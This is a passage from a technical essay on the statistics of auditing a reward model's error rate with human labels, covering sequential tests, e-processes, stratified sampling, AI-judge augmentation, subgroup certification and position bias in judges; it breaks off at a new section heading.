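Some statisticians think stopping rules should not matter. Frank Anscombe, who wrote in 1963 that "Sequential analysis is a hoax", held that an experimenter should feel free to stop at any time because the interpretation depends only on the data observed. Whether the stopping rule matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If good and bad models are equally common, an LR of 18 means a 95% probability that the model is bad, however the auditor decided to stop. If nine models in ten are good, the probability is only 67%. Anscombe's approach needs such a starting belief, and Armitage doubted that asking researchers to put their vague beliefs into numbers would help scientific communication. An auditor who promises a 5% false-alarm risk needs no starting belief but must follow the stopping rule.

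### Long runs and caps

Wald's test saves labels on average, but a single audit can need many more than the fixed plan. Under a normal approximation that assumes perfect labels, about 15% of audits of models with a 5% error rate are still undecided after 221 pairs. At a 7.2% error rate, about 30% are undecided after 221 pairs and about 5% after 500. Armitage considers this variability a possibly serious drawback in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*.

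An auditor with a limited budget will want to cap the number of pairs, and has to decide what happens to models that reach the cap. Failing them cannot raise the miss risk, because the cap then only turns some passes into fails. Failing them would, however, raise the false-alarm risk from about 4% to roughly 17% with a cap of 221 pairs, or to about 6% with a cap of 400. Choosing the verdict with the nearer boundary would instead split the extra risk between good and bad models.

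A high cap therefore does almost no harm, but a cap at the size of the fixed plan spoils the test. Statisticians have also designed "closed" plans, which set a maximum sample size from the start. According to *Sequential Analysis*, these can be only slightly less efficient than Wald's test at the two planned rates and more efficient in between. That seems a good tradeoff for an audit, since nobody knows beforehand whether the model's error rate is near 7%.

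### Betting against the null hypothesis

Wald's boundaries are easy to calculate when the auditor has chosen two exact rates and follows one stopping rule. An e-process, which is a running measure of evidence, gives the auditor more freedom because it limits the risk of a false alarm no matter when the auditor stops.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the reward model is bad. The null hypothesis is that the disagreement rate is at most q₀. After each pair, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

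1 + λ(X − q₀)

Here X is 1 if the human and the reward model disagree and 0 if they agree. The gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/q₀ before seeing the label. If the true disagreement rate is q, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(q − q₀), which is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so the gambler cannot make money on average.

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units. If the chance of getting there were more than 1 in 20, the average wealth at quitting would be more than the one unit the gambler started with, which is impossible in a game with no expected profit. So if the model is good, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, which is Ville's inequality. The auditor can check after every label because this limit applies to all the checks combined.

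In the example with 20% label noise, q₀ is 23% and the bad model's rate is 26%. The stake that makes wealth grow fastest against that model is (0.26 − 0.23)/(0.23 × 0.77), or 0.169. Each disagreement then multiplies the wealth by 1.130 and each agreement by 0.961. These are the factors in Wald's likelihood ratio. The wealth grows slowly, reaching only 1.28 after 100 pairs with 26 disagreements.

For the bad model, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.00247 per pair, so it takes about 1,213 pairs on average to reach ln(20) = 2.996. This bet alone can never pass a model, so the auditor needs a second bet, against the hypothesis that the disagreement rate is 26% or more. The auditor passes the model if the wealth from this second bet reaches 1/β, or 10. The audit ends when either bet reaches its threshold.

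| 20% label noise | Model with 5% errors | Model with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | 830 | 963 |
| Two e-processes | 859 | 1,009 |
| Fixed sample | 1,749 | 1,749 |

The two bets amount to Wald's test with boundaries of 20 and 0.1 instead of 18 and 0.105. The wider boundaries require 3% to 5% more labels but guarantee that the risks stay within 5% and 10%.

The test needs more labels when the auditor doesn't know which stake to use. Khosravi and Huo divide the starting money equally among five stakes. If one of them is the right one, the auditor has at least a fifth of the wealth that stake alone would have produced. In the noisy example, making up a factor of five takes up to about 650 labels, so an auditor who has already chosen the two rates should use the stake that fits them.

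An e-process also lets the auditor stop for reasons outside the test. If the money runs out when the wealth is 12, the auditor can report 12, and someone else can later continue from there with new pairs. The guarantee holds only if, for a good model, the chance of disagreement on the next pair never exceeds q₀, given everything seen so far. Label noise that rises as judges tire would violate this condition, and so would a long run of pairs from one careless judge.

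An auditor who wants an estimate can run a separate bet against every possible disagreement rate and keep the rates whose bets have not reached 1/α. These rates form a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results but is wider than an ordinary interval. For 7 errors in 100 perfectly labelled pairs, a confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all rates runs from 1.4% to 18.9%, compared with 2.9% to 13.9% for the exact 95% interval.

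### Savings reported for language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models and report reducing sample sizes by about 40% to over 90%. An auditor will probably see a smaller reduction, because the reported figures are usually measured against samples much larger than a well-planned fixed sample.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used Pocock's method on a leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points cut the evaluation by 80%, but the full benchmark has about 14,400 items, so the remaining 20% is about 2,900. Most of the saving comes from accepting a less precise answer, and someone who needed only that precision could have planned a smaller sample from the start.

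Arviv and colleagues' comparisons between models are more informative, since the test had to reach a conclusion. When two models were more than 2 points apart, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the items. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, the test typically used the whole benchmark. Arviv and colleagues propose using the method for human annotation too, but did not try it.

Savings are also large when most candidates are easy to classify. Khosravi and Huo needed 6.2% of a full evaluation to identify the top three of 395 language models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. When they considered only the twenty best models, they needed 31%. A company screening dozens of reward models, most of them clearly good or clearly bad, could expect savings similar to those with all 395 models. An audit of one borderline model is closer to the twenty-model case.

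In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), Kher, Wu and colleagues ran the same prompts many times, because a language model's answers vary. Choosing which prompt to rerun next cut the number of runs by 43–44% on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks and by more than half on a set of 80 chat prompts. This gave little advantage on harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. A reward model normally ranks the same pair the same way every time, so choosing which pair to rerun would not help an audit.

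*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) studies the setting closest to an audit. It builds confidence sequences for the accuracy of a single model and uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative. On some datasets, picking questions at random worked better than its more elaborate rules.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, a Google Research paper by Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), ranked language models using existing preference labels. Most of the labels came from people in two of the three datasets and from an AI judge in the third. For each pair of models, the method uses two e-processes, which are running measures of evidence, to test which model people prefer. A sorting algorithm determines which models to compare next.

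| Dataset | Models ranked | Share of labels used | Agreement with the labels | Agreement when using all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The last column is for a Bradley-Terry ranking. The rankings are almost as good with a small part of the data, but early stopping is only one of the reasons. There are 1,035 possible pairs among 46 models, and a standard merge sort compares at most 213 of them, so it skips about four-fifths of the pairs even without early stopping. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues saved more labels by tolerating a higher risk of error on comparisons that needed many labels to settle. They also used a language model to choose the prompts, but this needed fewer labels than random choice in only 57% to 59% of trials.

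Their results also illustrate how caps can reduce accuracy. Each comparison had a nominal 5% risk of error, yet on PPE the method picked the right winner only about 86% of the time. They attribute the lower accuracy on PPE to the dataset having fewer than 100 labels for each pair of models.

Each comparison between language models is also easier to settle than an audit. If people prefer one model 60% of the time, a bet against equal quality takes about 149 labels on average to reach 20 units. The same kind of bet takes about 1,213 labels to tell a 26% disagreement rate from 23%. An audit of one reward model also has no other comparisons to skip.

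## Choosing which pairs to check

An auditor of one reward model can still use fewer labels by choosing which pairs people compare. The sample sizes so far assume simple random sampling, in which a computer draws pairs from a list, each with the same chance of selection. The auditor needs to know nothing about the pairs, and the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the list, though the list may lack the kinds of pairs that training later produces. But most labels confirm rankings that were never in doubt. At a 5% error rate, 221 random pairs contain only about 11 errors.

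### Sampling by reward margin

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population of pairs into groups, samples each group separately, and averages the groups' error rates, weighting each by the group's share of the population. The reward margin is convenient for defining the groups because the auditor knows it for every pair before collecting any labels.

Suppose 20% of pairs are close, with a small margin and a 30% error rate, and the other 80% are clear, with a 2% error rate. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. To get the variance of the stratified estimate, the auditor calculates

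(share of population)² × ε(1 − ε) / (labels in the group)

for each group, where ε is the group's error rate, and adds the results. The table compares three ways of spending 200 labels.

| Method | Close pairs checked | Clear pairs checked | Standard error | Cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 40 | about 160 | 1.87 points | – |
| Proportional allocation | 40 | 160 | 1.70 points | 18% |
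| Optimal allocation | 90 | 110 | 1.44 points | 41% |

Proportional allocation gives each group a share of the labels equal to its share of the pairs. This helps because a random sample could easily contain 32 or 48 close pairs instead of 40, which would shift the estimate. Optimal allocation, or Neyman allocation, gives more labels to groups whose results vary more. Each group's share of the labels is proportional to its share of the pairs times √(ε(1 − ε)). That product is 0.092 for the close pairs and 0.112 for the clear ones, so 45% of the labels go to close pairs.

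In the running example, optimal allocation would reduce the sample from 221 pairs to about 127 if four-fifths of the errors fell on the close fifth of the pairs. The auditor would compare the weighted error rate with the cutoff instead of counting errors.

Label noise removes most of this saving. The next table repeats the calculation for the 7.6% model, with the same noise in both groups.

| Label noise | Cut in variance, proportional | Cut in variance, optimal |
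|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 41% |
| 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 2% | 3% |

At 20% noise, judges disagree with the reward model on 38% of close pairs and 21% of clear ones. Results then vary by similar amounts in both groups, so shifting labels from one group to the other gains little. Stratifying by margin is mainly worthwhile for auditors who use experts.

It also works only if the margin predicts errors. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) sorted pairs of speech recordings by the gap between their human quality ratings. Even the best conventional reward model got at least 40% of the closest pairs wrong, and error rates fell markedly as the gap widened. But an auditor doesn't know the human gap in advance, and a reward model's own margin can be misleading. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a standard Bradley-Terry reward model averaged a margin of 3.83, which corresponds to 98% confidence,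 on the pairs it ranked wrongly. A model trained on graded preferences averaged 0.50 on its errors. An auditor could check whether the margin predicts errors on pilot data as *WildReward* (2026) does, by dropping all pairs below some margin, recalculating the accuracy, and repeating with a higher margin.

A wrong guess about where the errors are can make stratification less precise than simple random sampling. Suppose the auditor checks 90 close and 110 clear pairs, but the true error rates are 10% for close pairs and 7% for clear ones. The overall rate is still 7.6% and the weighted estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is 19% higher than under simple random sampling. Proportional allocation doesn't have this risk, so it is the safer choice without a pilot.

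*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses simulations to show how much the allocation of checks can matter. It grouped a language model's 8,000 exam answers by the model's stated confidence and checked 200 of them. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with optimal allocation. Simple random sampling would give about 2.76 (calculated from the model's accuracy of 80.54%). Equal numbers did badly because most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so many checks went to groups that hardly affected the overall estimate. The model's poorly calibrated confidence did not bias the estimates, because it was used only to form the groups.

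### Weighting an uneven sample

With optimal allocation, the 200 checked pairs contain about 29 errors, or 14.6%. That is nearly twice the true rate of 7.6%, because close pairs are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the pair's chance of selection. If the population has 10,000 pairs, each of the 90 checked close pairs represents 22 pairs and each of the 110 checked clear pairs represents 73. The expected weighted totals are 600 errors among close pairs and 160 among clear ones, or 7.6% of all pairs.

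Weighting can't help an auditor who checks only suspicious pairs, because none of the checked pairs represent the unchecked ones. In this example, checking only close pairs gives an error rate of 30%. Assuming that every clear pair is right gives an overall error rate of 6.0%, which leaves out about a fifth of the errors. The audit would give the same results for a worse model with the same error rate on close pairs but a 5% error rate on clear pairs, which makes its overall error rate 10%.

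Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, combined a full check of suspicious cases with a random sample of the others. They were testing a program that looks for signs that a language model has reproduced the published fix to a software bug. They had 84 outputs from each of two models and reviewed every output that the program or a looser text-matching test flagged, as well as the 15 others that overlapped most with the published fix. They then drew 20 at random from the remaining 61 outputs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 20 from the remaining 64 for GPT-4.1, so each randomly drawn output counted as 3.05 or 3.20 outputs, respectively.

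For GPT-4.1, the reviewers agreed that three outputs showed signs of reproducing the fix, and the program had caught one of them. That is a detection rate of 33% without weights and 19% with them. The weighted rate is lower because one of the two missed outputs was in the random part and counts as 3.2 misses, so the rate is 1 / (1 + 1 + 3.2) = 0.19. Weights correct the bias, but three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the exact 95% interval for the unweighted rate runs from 1% to 91%.

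The reviewers also knew which outputs the program had flagged, and Yang and colleagues warn that this may have biased the reviewers toward agreeing with the program. In a reward model audit, the judges should not know whether a pair is in the close or the clear group.

Very uneven sampling also makes the estimate unstable. If the auditor checks only 10 of the 8,000 clear pairs, each represents 800, so a single error among the 10 adds 8 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

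Active selection changes each item's chance of being checked as labels arrive. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* starts with human labels for at least 30 randomly chosen items, then sends an item to a person more often when the human label is hard to predict. Every item keeps some minimum chance of being chosen. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385 random labels, but it is valid only if the auditor looks at the results once.

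Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same correction to an e-process. They multiply each update by the prompt's probability under the target distribution, divided by its probability of being selected. With this correction, poor predictions about which prompts are informative waste labels but don't raise the risk of a false conclusion.

### Using AI judges for the rest

An AI judge can label every pair cheaply while people label a random part. Prediction-powered inference, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines it, combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. For an audit, the estimated disagreement rate is

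h + λ × (a_all − a_checked)

Here h is the share of human-checked pairs on which the person contradicts the reward model, a_checked is the share of those same pairs on which the AI judge contradicts it, and a_all is the share of pairs in the whole population on which the AI judge contradicts it. The number λ sets how much the AI labels count.

Suppose that people disagree with the reward model on 9% of 400 random pairs, and that the AI judge disagrees with it on 13% of the same 400 pairs and 12% of all 10,000. The sample then seems to contain slightly too many pairs that the reward model got wrong. With λ = 1, the auditor subtracts the AI judge's one-point difference from 9% and estimates 8%. With λ = 0, the auditor ignores the AI judge and reports 9%.

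PPI++, a version of the method, adjusts λ to how useful the predictions are. This matters a great deal when the reward model makes few errors. For example, if the reward model has a 5% error rate, the experts are always right and the AI judge has 20% noise, setting λ to 1 would require about 3.5 times as many expert labels as ignoring the AI judge. The best λ, about 0.16, would require 10% fewer labels than ignoring it.

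Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels such a design needs. The estimator there is "doubly robust", meaning that it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The auditor sets the selection probabilities, so bad AI predictions can't invalidate the result. Let n* be the number of human labels needed without AI, N the number of pairs the AI labels, and ρ the correlation between the human results and the predictions. Rearranging Kim's variance formula, the number of human labels is

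n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²))

As N grows, the number of human labels needed falls toward n* × (1 − ρ²), so AI labels can reduce it by at most a fraction ρ². In Kim's example, n* is 200, ρ² is 0.70 and the AI labels 2,000 items. People then need to label 65 items, and more AI labels could not reduce that below 60.

The auditor has to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the audit will collect too few labels. If ρ² is really 0.5, the 65 labels give about the same precision as 126 ordinary ones instead of 200.

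When the AI judge is better at predicting human labels in some groups than in others, people should check a larger share of the pairs in the groups where it predicts less well. Kim's example has two groups of 500, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best design uses 33 human labels in the first and 61 in the second, or 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the gain is small. The largest gain across the cases Kim tried was 12.9%.

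A ρ² of 0.70 is far too high an estimate for most reward model audits. The relevant correlation is between the human's disagreements with the reward model and the AI judge's, and when the reward model is good, those disagreements are mostly label noise. The table gives the largest saving for a reward model with a 5% error rate, assuming all errors are independent.

| AI judge's noise | Saving if human labels are always right | Saving if human labels have 20% noise |
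|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 4% |
| 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% |

In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice in 68.34% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. If voters chose wrongly 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent of the AI's, the AI would be wrong about 19% of the time, and using its labels would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 1%. The reduction would be larger if the AI's labels could predict the voters' mistakes, for example because both favored responses with bullet points. But this would only give the auditor a more precise measure of how people vote, including their mistakes.

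Another approach uses the human labels only to measure the AI judge's error rates, then corrects the AI's count. This can take more human labels than using no AI judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested 56 combinations of a model and an AI judge on one set of exam questions, and only 6 would have saved human labels. On a second set, with images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate but provided no information. An AI judge has the same problem with a reward model that is right on 95% of pairs, because it could be 95% accurate by always agreeing with the reward model.

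### When the AI judge shares the reward model's mistakes

AI judges, like human ones, can share the reward model's mistakes. If an AI judge and the reward model are each wrong on 10% of pairs, including 5% on which both are wrong, they disagree on 10% of pairs. Correcting that count as if their errors were independent would again give an estimated error rate of zero for the reward model.

Random human checks prevent this. If experts who are always right check a random sample, the estimate still centres on 10%, however λ is set. The overlap only makes the AI labels less useful, reducing the largest saving from 39% to 20%. At the extreme, an AI judge that copies the reward model on every pair never contradicts it, so the estimate is the same as the one from human labels alone. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* likewise doesn't require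 AI judges to be independent, because its validity comes from randomly selecting items for human labelling.

The guarantee covers only errors that the humans don't share. It also doesn't hold if the auditor sends people only the pairs on which the AI judge and the reward model disagree. To keep it, the auditor also has to send them a small random sample of the other pairs and weight the pairs correctly.

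### Separate verdicts for subgroups

An auditor who wants a separate verdict for each of ten languages or topics needs a separate sample from each, because a subgroup with 1% of the pairs would contribute only two or three of the 233 pairs in the fixed plan. The overall rate is then the average of the subgroup rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of all pairs.

Under the zero-error plan, 59 pairs without an error rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, so ten subgroups need 590 pairs. But the chance of wrongly passing at least one subgroup grows with the number of tests. If all ten had an error rate of exactly 5%, at least one would pass 39% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false pass below 5% by dividing the permitted 5% risk by the number of tests. Each subgroup then needs 104 pairs without an error, or 1,040 in total.

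The auditor needs the correction only to certify subgroups individually, for example to approve the model for just the seven languages that passed. If the auditor will approve the reward model only when all ten subgroups pass, 590 pairs are enough, because each bad subgroup has less than a 5% chance of passing.

Good models often fail both versions. A subgroup with a 1% error rate has no errors in 59 pairs 55% of the time, and ten such subgroups all have none only 0.3% of the time. Good models fail the two-point plan that distinguishes 5% from 10% less often, but it requires about 2,210 pairs for ten subgroups, or about 6,300 if the auditor divides both risks by ten.

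False-discovery control is a compromise. Instead of limiting the chance of even one false certificate, it limits the expected share of certificates that are false. In the usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor calculates a p-value for each subgroup, which is the chance of a result at least this good if the error rate were at the limit. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 5% / 10, and certifies every subgroup up to that point. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on how many subgroups do well:

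| Subgroups with no errors, out of ten | Pairs needed in each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59 |
| 9 | 61 |
| 5 | 72 |
| 1 | 104 |

Zang and colleagues used a variant of this procedure to test reward models under ten kinds of alteration to prompts and responses. It suits a search for weaknesses, where a few false alarms among many findings do little harm. The Bonferroni correction seems better for certifying that a reward model is safe to use in each subgroup, because even one false certificate could do harm.

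### How reliable small audits are

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured how audits improve with size by drawing smaller samples from a larger audit. The larger audit tested whether five language models do better on a benchmark's published wording than on rewrites of the same questions, using 200 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (science). Opoku and Banahene then drew 2,000 random subsamples at each of four sizes. In the table below, the margin of error is for the gap between scores on published and rewritten questions, and the other columns concern the ranking of the models on the rewrites.

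| Questions | Margin of error | Pairs of models in the right order | All five in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 25 | 14.2 points | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K, 50 | 10.1 points | 95% | 50% |
| GSM8K, 100 | 7.0 points | 97% | 62% |
| GSM8K, 150 | 5.6 points | 98% | 73% |
| ARC, 25 | 9.3 points | 78% | 15% |
| ARC, 50 | 6.7 points | 86% | 25% |
| ARC, 100 | 4.7 points | 94% | 49% |
| ARC, 150 | 3.8 points | 97% | 67% |

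A few dozen questions were enough to order most pairs of models because the scores were far apart, ranging from 43% to 80% on GSM8K. The full ranking was much less reliable because on each benchmark two of the models were only 1 point apart. The results also overstate the accuracy of the larger subsamples, because the "right" order is the order on all 200 questions, and a subsample of 150 contains most of them. A small sample should also be enough to rank reward models that differ greatly in quality, though human preferences would be noisier labels than the known answers to these questions.

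Small audits can also overstate their precision. Opoku and Banahene calculated how often an ordinary 95% interval, based on the normal approximation, contains the true value when most items show no gap. For a population of 1,000 items, the interval contained the true value 91.3% of the time with 50 items, 94.7% with 200 and 95.0% with 500. They therefore use a more conservative interval when an audit has fewer than 200 items or fewer than 30 with a gap.

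A low error rate causes the same problem in a reward model audit. At a 5% error rate, 50 random pairs contain no errors 7.7% of the time, and the ordinary interval then has a width of zero. Across all samples, that interval contains the true rate only 92% of the time. The exact binomial interval avoids this problem in a simple random sample, but a weighted estimate has no equally simple fix. In the stratified example, the 110 clear pairs contain no errors in 11% of audits. The auditor would then estimate the error rate on clear pairs as zero, with no apparent uncertainty, even though the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 2.7%. Reporting an exact interval for each group alongside the weighted total would show that uncertainty.

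## Experiments on position bias and blinding

The sample sizes so far assume that a judge's choice depends only on the two responses. It can also depend on where they appear on the screen, or on a hint about which one the reward model prefers. Either can shift the disagreement rate by about as much as the difference between a good reward model and a bad one, and checking more pairs does not remove this shift.

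### How position bias enters the error rate

Suppose judges lean towards the right-hand response. A response is then b percentage points more likely to win on the right than it would be with unbiased judges, and b points less likely to win on the left. If the reward model's favourite (the response with the higher score) always appears on the right, judges choose it more often and the disagreement rate falls from q to q − b. If the favourite always appears on the left, the rate rises to q + b. Counterbalancing puts the favourite on each side equally often, so the average is

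½(q − b) + ½(q + b) = q

The table applies this to the running example with 20% label noise and a lean of 2.5 points.

| Position of the reward model's favourite | Disagreement rate, 5% model | Disagreement rate, 10% model | Estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side equally often | 23% | 26% | 5% and 10% |
| Always on the side judges lean towards | 20.5% | 23.5% | 0.8% and 5.8% |
| Always on the other side | 25.5% | 28.5% | 9.2% and 14.2% |

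The lean is nearly as large as the 3-point difference the audit is meant to detect. If the favourite is always on the popular side, the 1,749-pair plan passes the bad model almost 90% of the time. If it is always on the other side, the plan fails the good model about 80% of the time.

It is easy to show the better response on the same side every time by mistake, because preference files often list it first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar mistake with multiple-choice questions. One question set stores the correct answer as the first of four options, and the interface kept that order. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on question sets with shuffled options. The paper attributes the difference to position bias, but the figure would be the same if people had no position bias and got 38% of the questions right.

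### How large the bias is in people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare the two responses to each prompt in a dataset for training reward models. Response 2 won 41.6% of the comparisons, Response 1 won 36.5%, and the rest showed no overall preference. Splitting the rest evenly gives Response 2 about 52.5%, which is about 2.5 points above an even split. With roughly 9,100 prompts (calculated from the published totals), a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

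Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. Annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. Separate helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with Response 2 rated higher on 39.3% of prompts and Response 1 on 33.9%. This gap fits the second explanation, but position could have influenced the ratings too, because annotators gave them in the same task, just before choosing.

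Showing each pair in both orders would have helped separate the two causes. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) write the log-odds of choosing response A as 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second, where θ is the judge's preference for A and β is the bias towards the first position. Either order alone gives only θ + β or θ − β. Adding the two log-odds and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. Zhang and colleagues state this for AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people.

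Most of the gap in *HelpSteer2-Preference* came from slight preferences, which favoured Response 2 by 18.5% to 14.8%. A bias that acts on the log-odds would produce this pattern. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, adds a term δ to the Bradley-Terry log-odds of the response shown first. A δ of 0.1 raises that response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5% when the two responses are equally good, but only from 90% to 90.9% when it is much better. Position therefore matters most on close pairs, where reward models probably also make most of their errors.

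*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 human judgments of 30 language models in ten Indian languages, taking the majority view of three annotators on each item. To test for position bias, the team repeated 10% of the pairwise comparisons with the responses swapped, which is nearly 2,000 comparisons (calculated from the published totals). The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and annotators showed no particular preference for either side.

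This is evidence against large biases, but 90% consistency still allows a bias of up to 5 points towards one side, if every changed verdict favoured that side. The models also ranged from very good to barely usable in some of the languages, so many comparisons were probably easy. An audit of a good reward model is likely to contain closer pairs.

For *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 75 crowdworkers in groups of three. Each group judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, in both orders, within a single task. On average, people chose the same position both times on 20% of pairs, compared with about 25% for someone choosing at random.

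That 20% appears to cover only the more common direction, such as choosing the first answer twice. The lean toward the first answer would then be between zero, if people chose the second answer twice equally often, and 10 points, if they never did. Ordinary noise could explain most of the figure, since a judge who errs independently 20% of the time would choose the first answer twice on 16% of pairs and the second answer twice on another 16%.

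Tasters try samples one after another, so food scientists treat serving order as part of the design. A triangle test has six possible orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB and BBA), and testers normally serve each equally often. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) also counterbalanced the order when they showed 94 people two chatbot responses in sequence, as text or audio. The second response received 2.6 more points out of 100, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.7. They detected no difference in this effect between text and audio.

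A bonus of 2.6 points would mostly change close decisions, since people reading text rated the winner 42 points higher on average when they chose one. The bonus doesn't convert directly into how much more often people would choose a response in the favored position, and people who see both responses side by side may behave differently. But its direction matches the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and uneven quality can't be the cause here because each response appeared in both positions.

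A position bias of a few points in human judges is therefore plausible, though none of these studies measured it precisely enough for an auditor to subtract it. AI judges can be much more biased. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), swapping the order of the options reversed 24% to 53% of AI judges' forced choices.

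### Designing the bias out

Measuring the lean first would take more labels than the audit itself. Distinguishing a side that wins 52.5% of choices from one that wins 50% takes about 4,000 labels, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and a 10% risk of missing the lean. Because the reward model's ranking already predicts most choices, the auditor can reduce this to about 3,000 by comparing the disagreement rate when the model's favourite is on the left with the rate when it is on the right. Both figures are well above the audit's 1,749 labels, so it makes more sense to stop the bias from affecting the result.

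The simplest method is to choose the side at random for each pair. In 1,749 pairs, the share with the reward model's favourite on the left typically differs from half by 1.2 percentage points. If raters lean towards one side by 2.5 points, this imbalance moves the disagreement rate by 0.06 points, compared with ordinary sampling variation of about 1 point. The planned sample size already allows for both.

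Exact balance removes even that imbalance, but it would save only about six of the 1,749 labels. With a lean of 10 points, it would save nearly 100. Exact balance helps most in small groups. A sequential test may stop after a few dozen pairs, and individual judges may lean in different directions, so the auditor should balance the sides within each judge's work and within short blocks. For example, the favourite could appear on the left five times in each block of ten, in shuffled order.

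The auditor has to balance how often the response the reward model prefers appears as A and as B. Watts and colleagues showed each language model equally often in each position, which suits a ranking of language models. In an audit, that scheme could still put the reward model's preferred response on one side more often.

A third option is to show each pair to two judges, with the sides swapped for the second. This cancels position bias within every pair, so a run of close pairs on one side can't distort the result. It uses more labels than single labelling, but an auditor who already plans to label about 925 pairs twice to estimate the noise can swap the sides without collecting more labels. Disagreement between the two judges on one pair is weak evidence of position bias, since they may have different tastes or have made a mistake.

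Counterbalancing cancels the direction of the bias, but the bias can still add noise to the labels. Suppose the 5-point gap exists because judges pick the right-hand response on 5% of comparisons without considering the content. With balanced sides, those labels contradict the reward model half the time, which raises label noise from 20% to 21.5%. An auditor who still assumes 20% noise will estimate the good model's error rate at about 7%. Estimating the noise from the audit's own counterbalanced labels avoids this mistake.

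### Repeating a swapped pair to the same judge

Showing one judge the same pair twice, with the sides swapped, can reveal position bias with fewer comparisons. A judge who picks the right-hand response both times was either influenced by position or changed their mind. Ordinary changes of mind should favour neither side, so over many pairs the share where the judge picks the right-hand response twice, minus the share where they pick the left-hand response twice, equals 2b.

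The number of pairs needed to detect position bias depends on how consistently judges choose when the order is swapped. If they pick the same side both times on 10% of pairs, detecting a 2.5-point lean toward one side takes about 400 pairs, or 800 labels. If they do so on 32% of pairs, it takes about 1,300 pairs. Watts and colleagues repeated a tenth of their comparisons. Doing the same in a 1,749-pair audit would give only 175 repeats, enough to detect a lean of 5 or 6 points if judges pick the same side both times on 20% of pairs.

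A judge who sees the same pair in both orders may recognize it and repeat the earlier answer to appear consistent, which hides position bias. Koo and colleagues put both orders into one task of 30 comparisons about a single question, so their workers had a good chance of recognizing the repeated pairs.

Waiting a few days should help, but people also change their minds in that time, particularly when their preference is slight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found this with identical pairs. An auditor who uses swapped repeats should therefore include some unswapped ones to measure how often people change their answers when the order stays the same. Neither kind of repeat should count as a new pair in the audit.

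### What judges must not see

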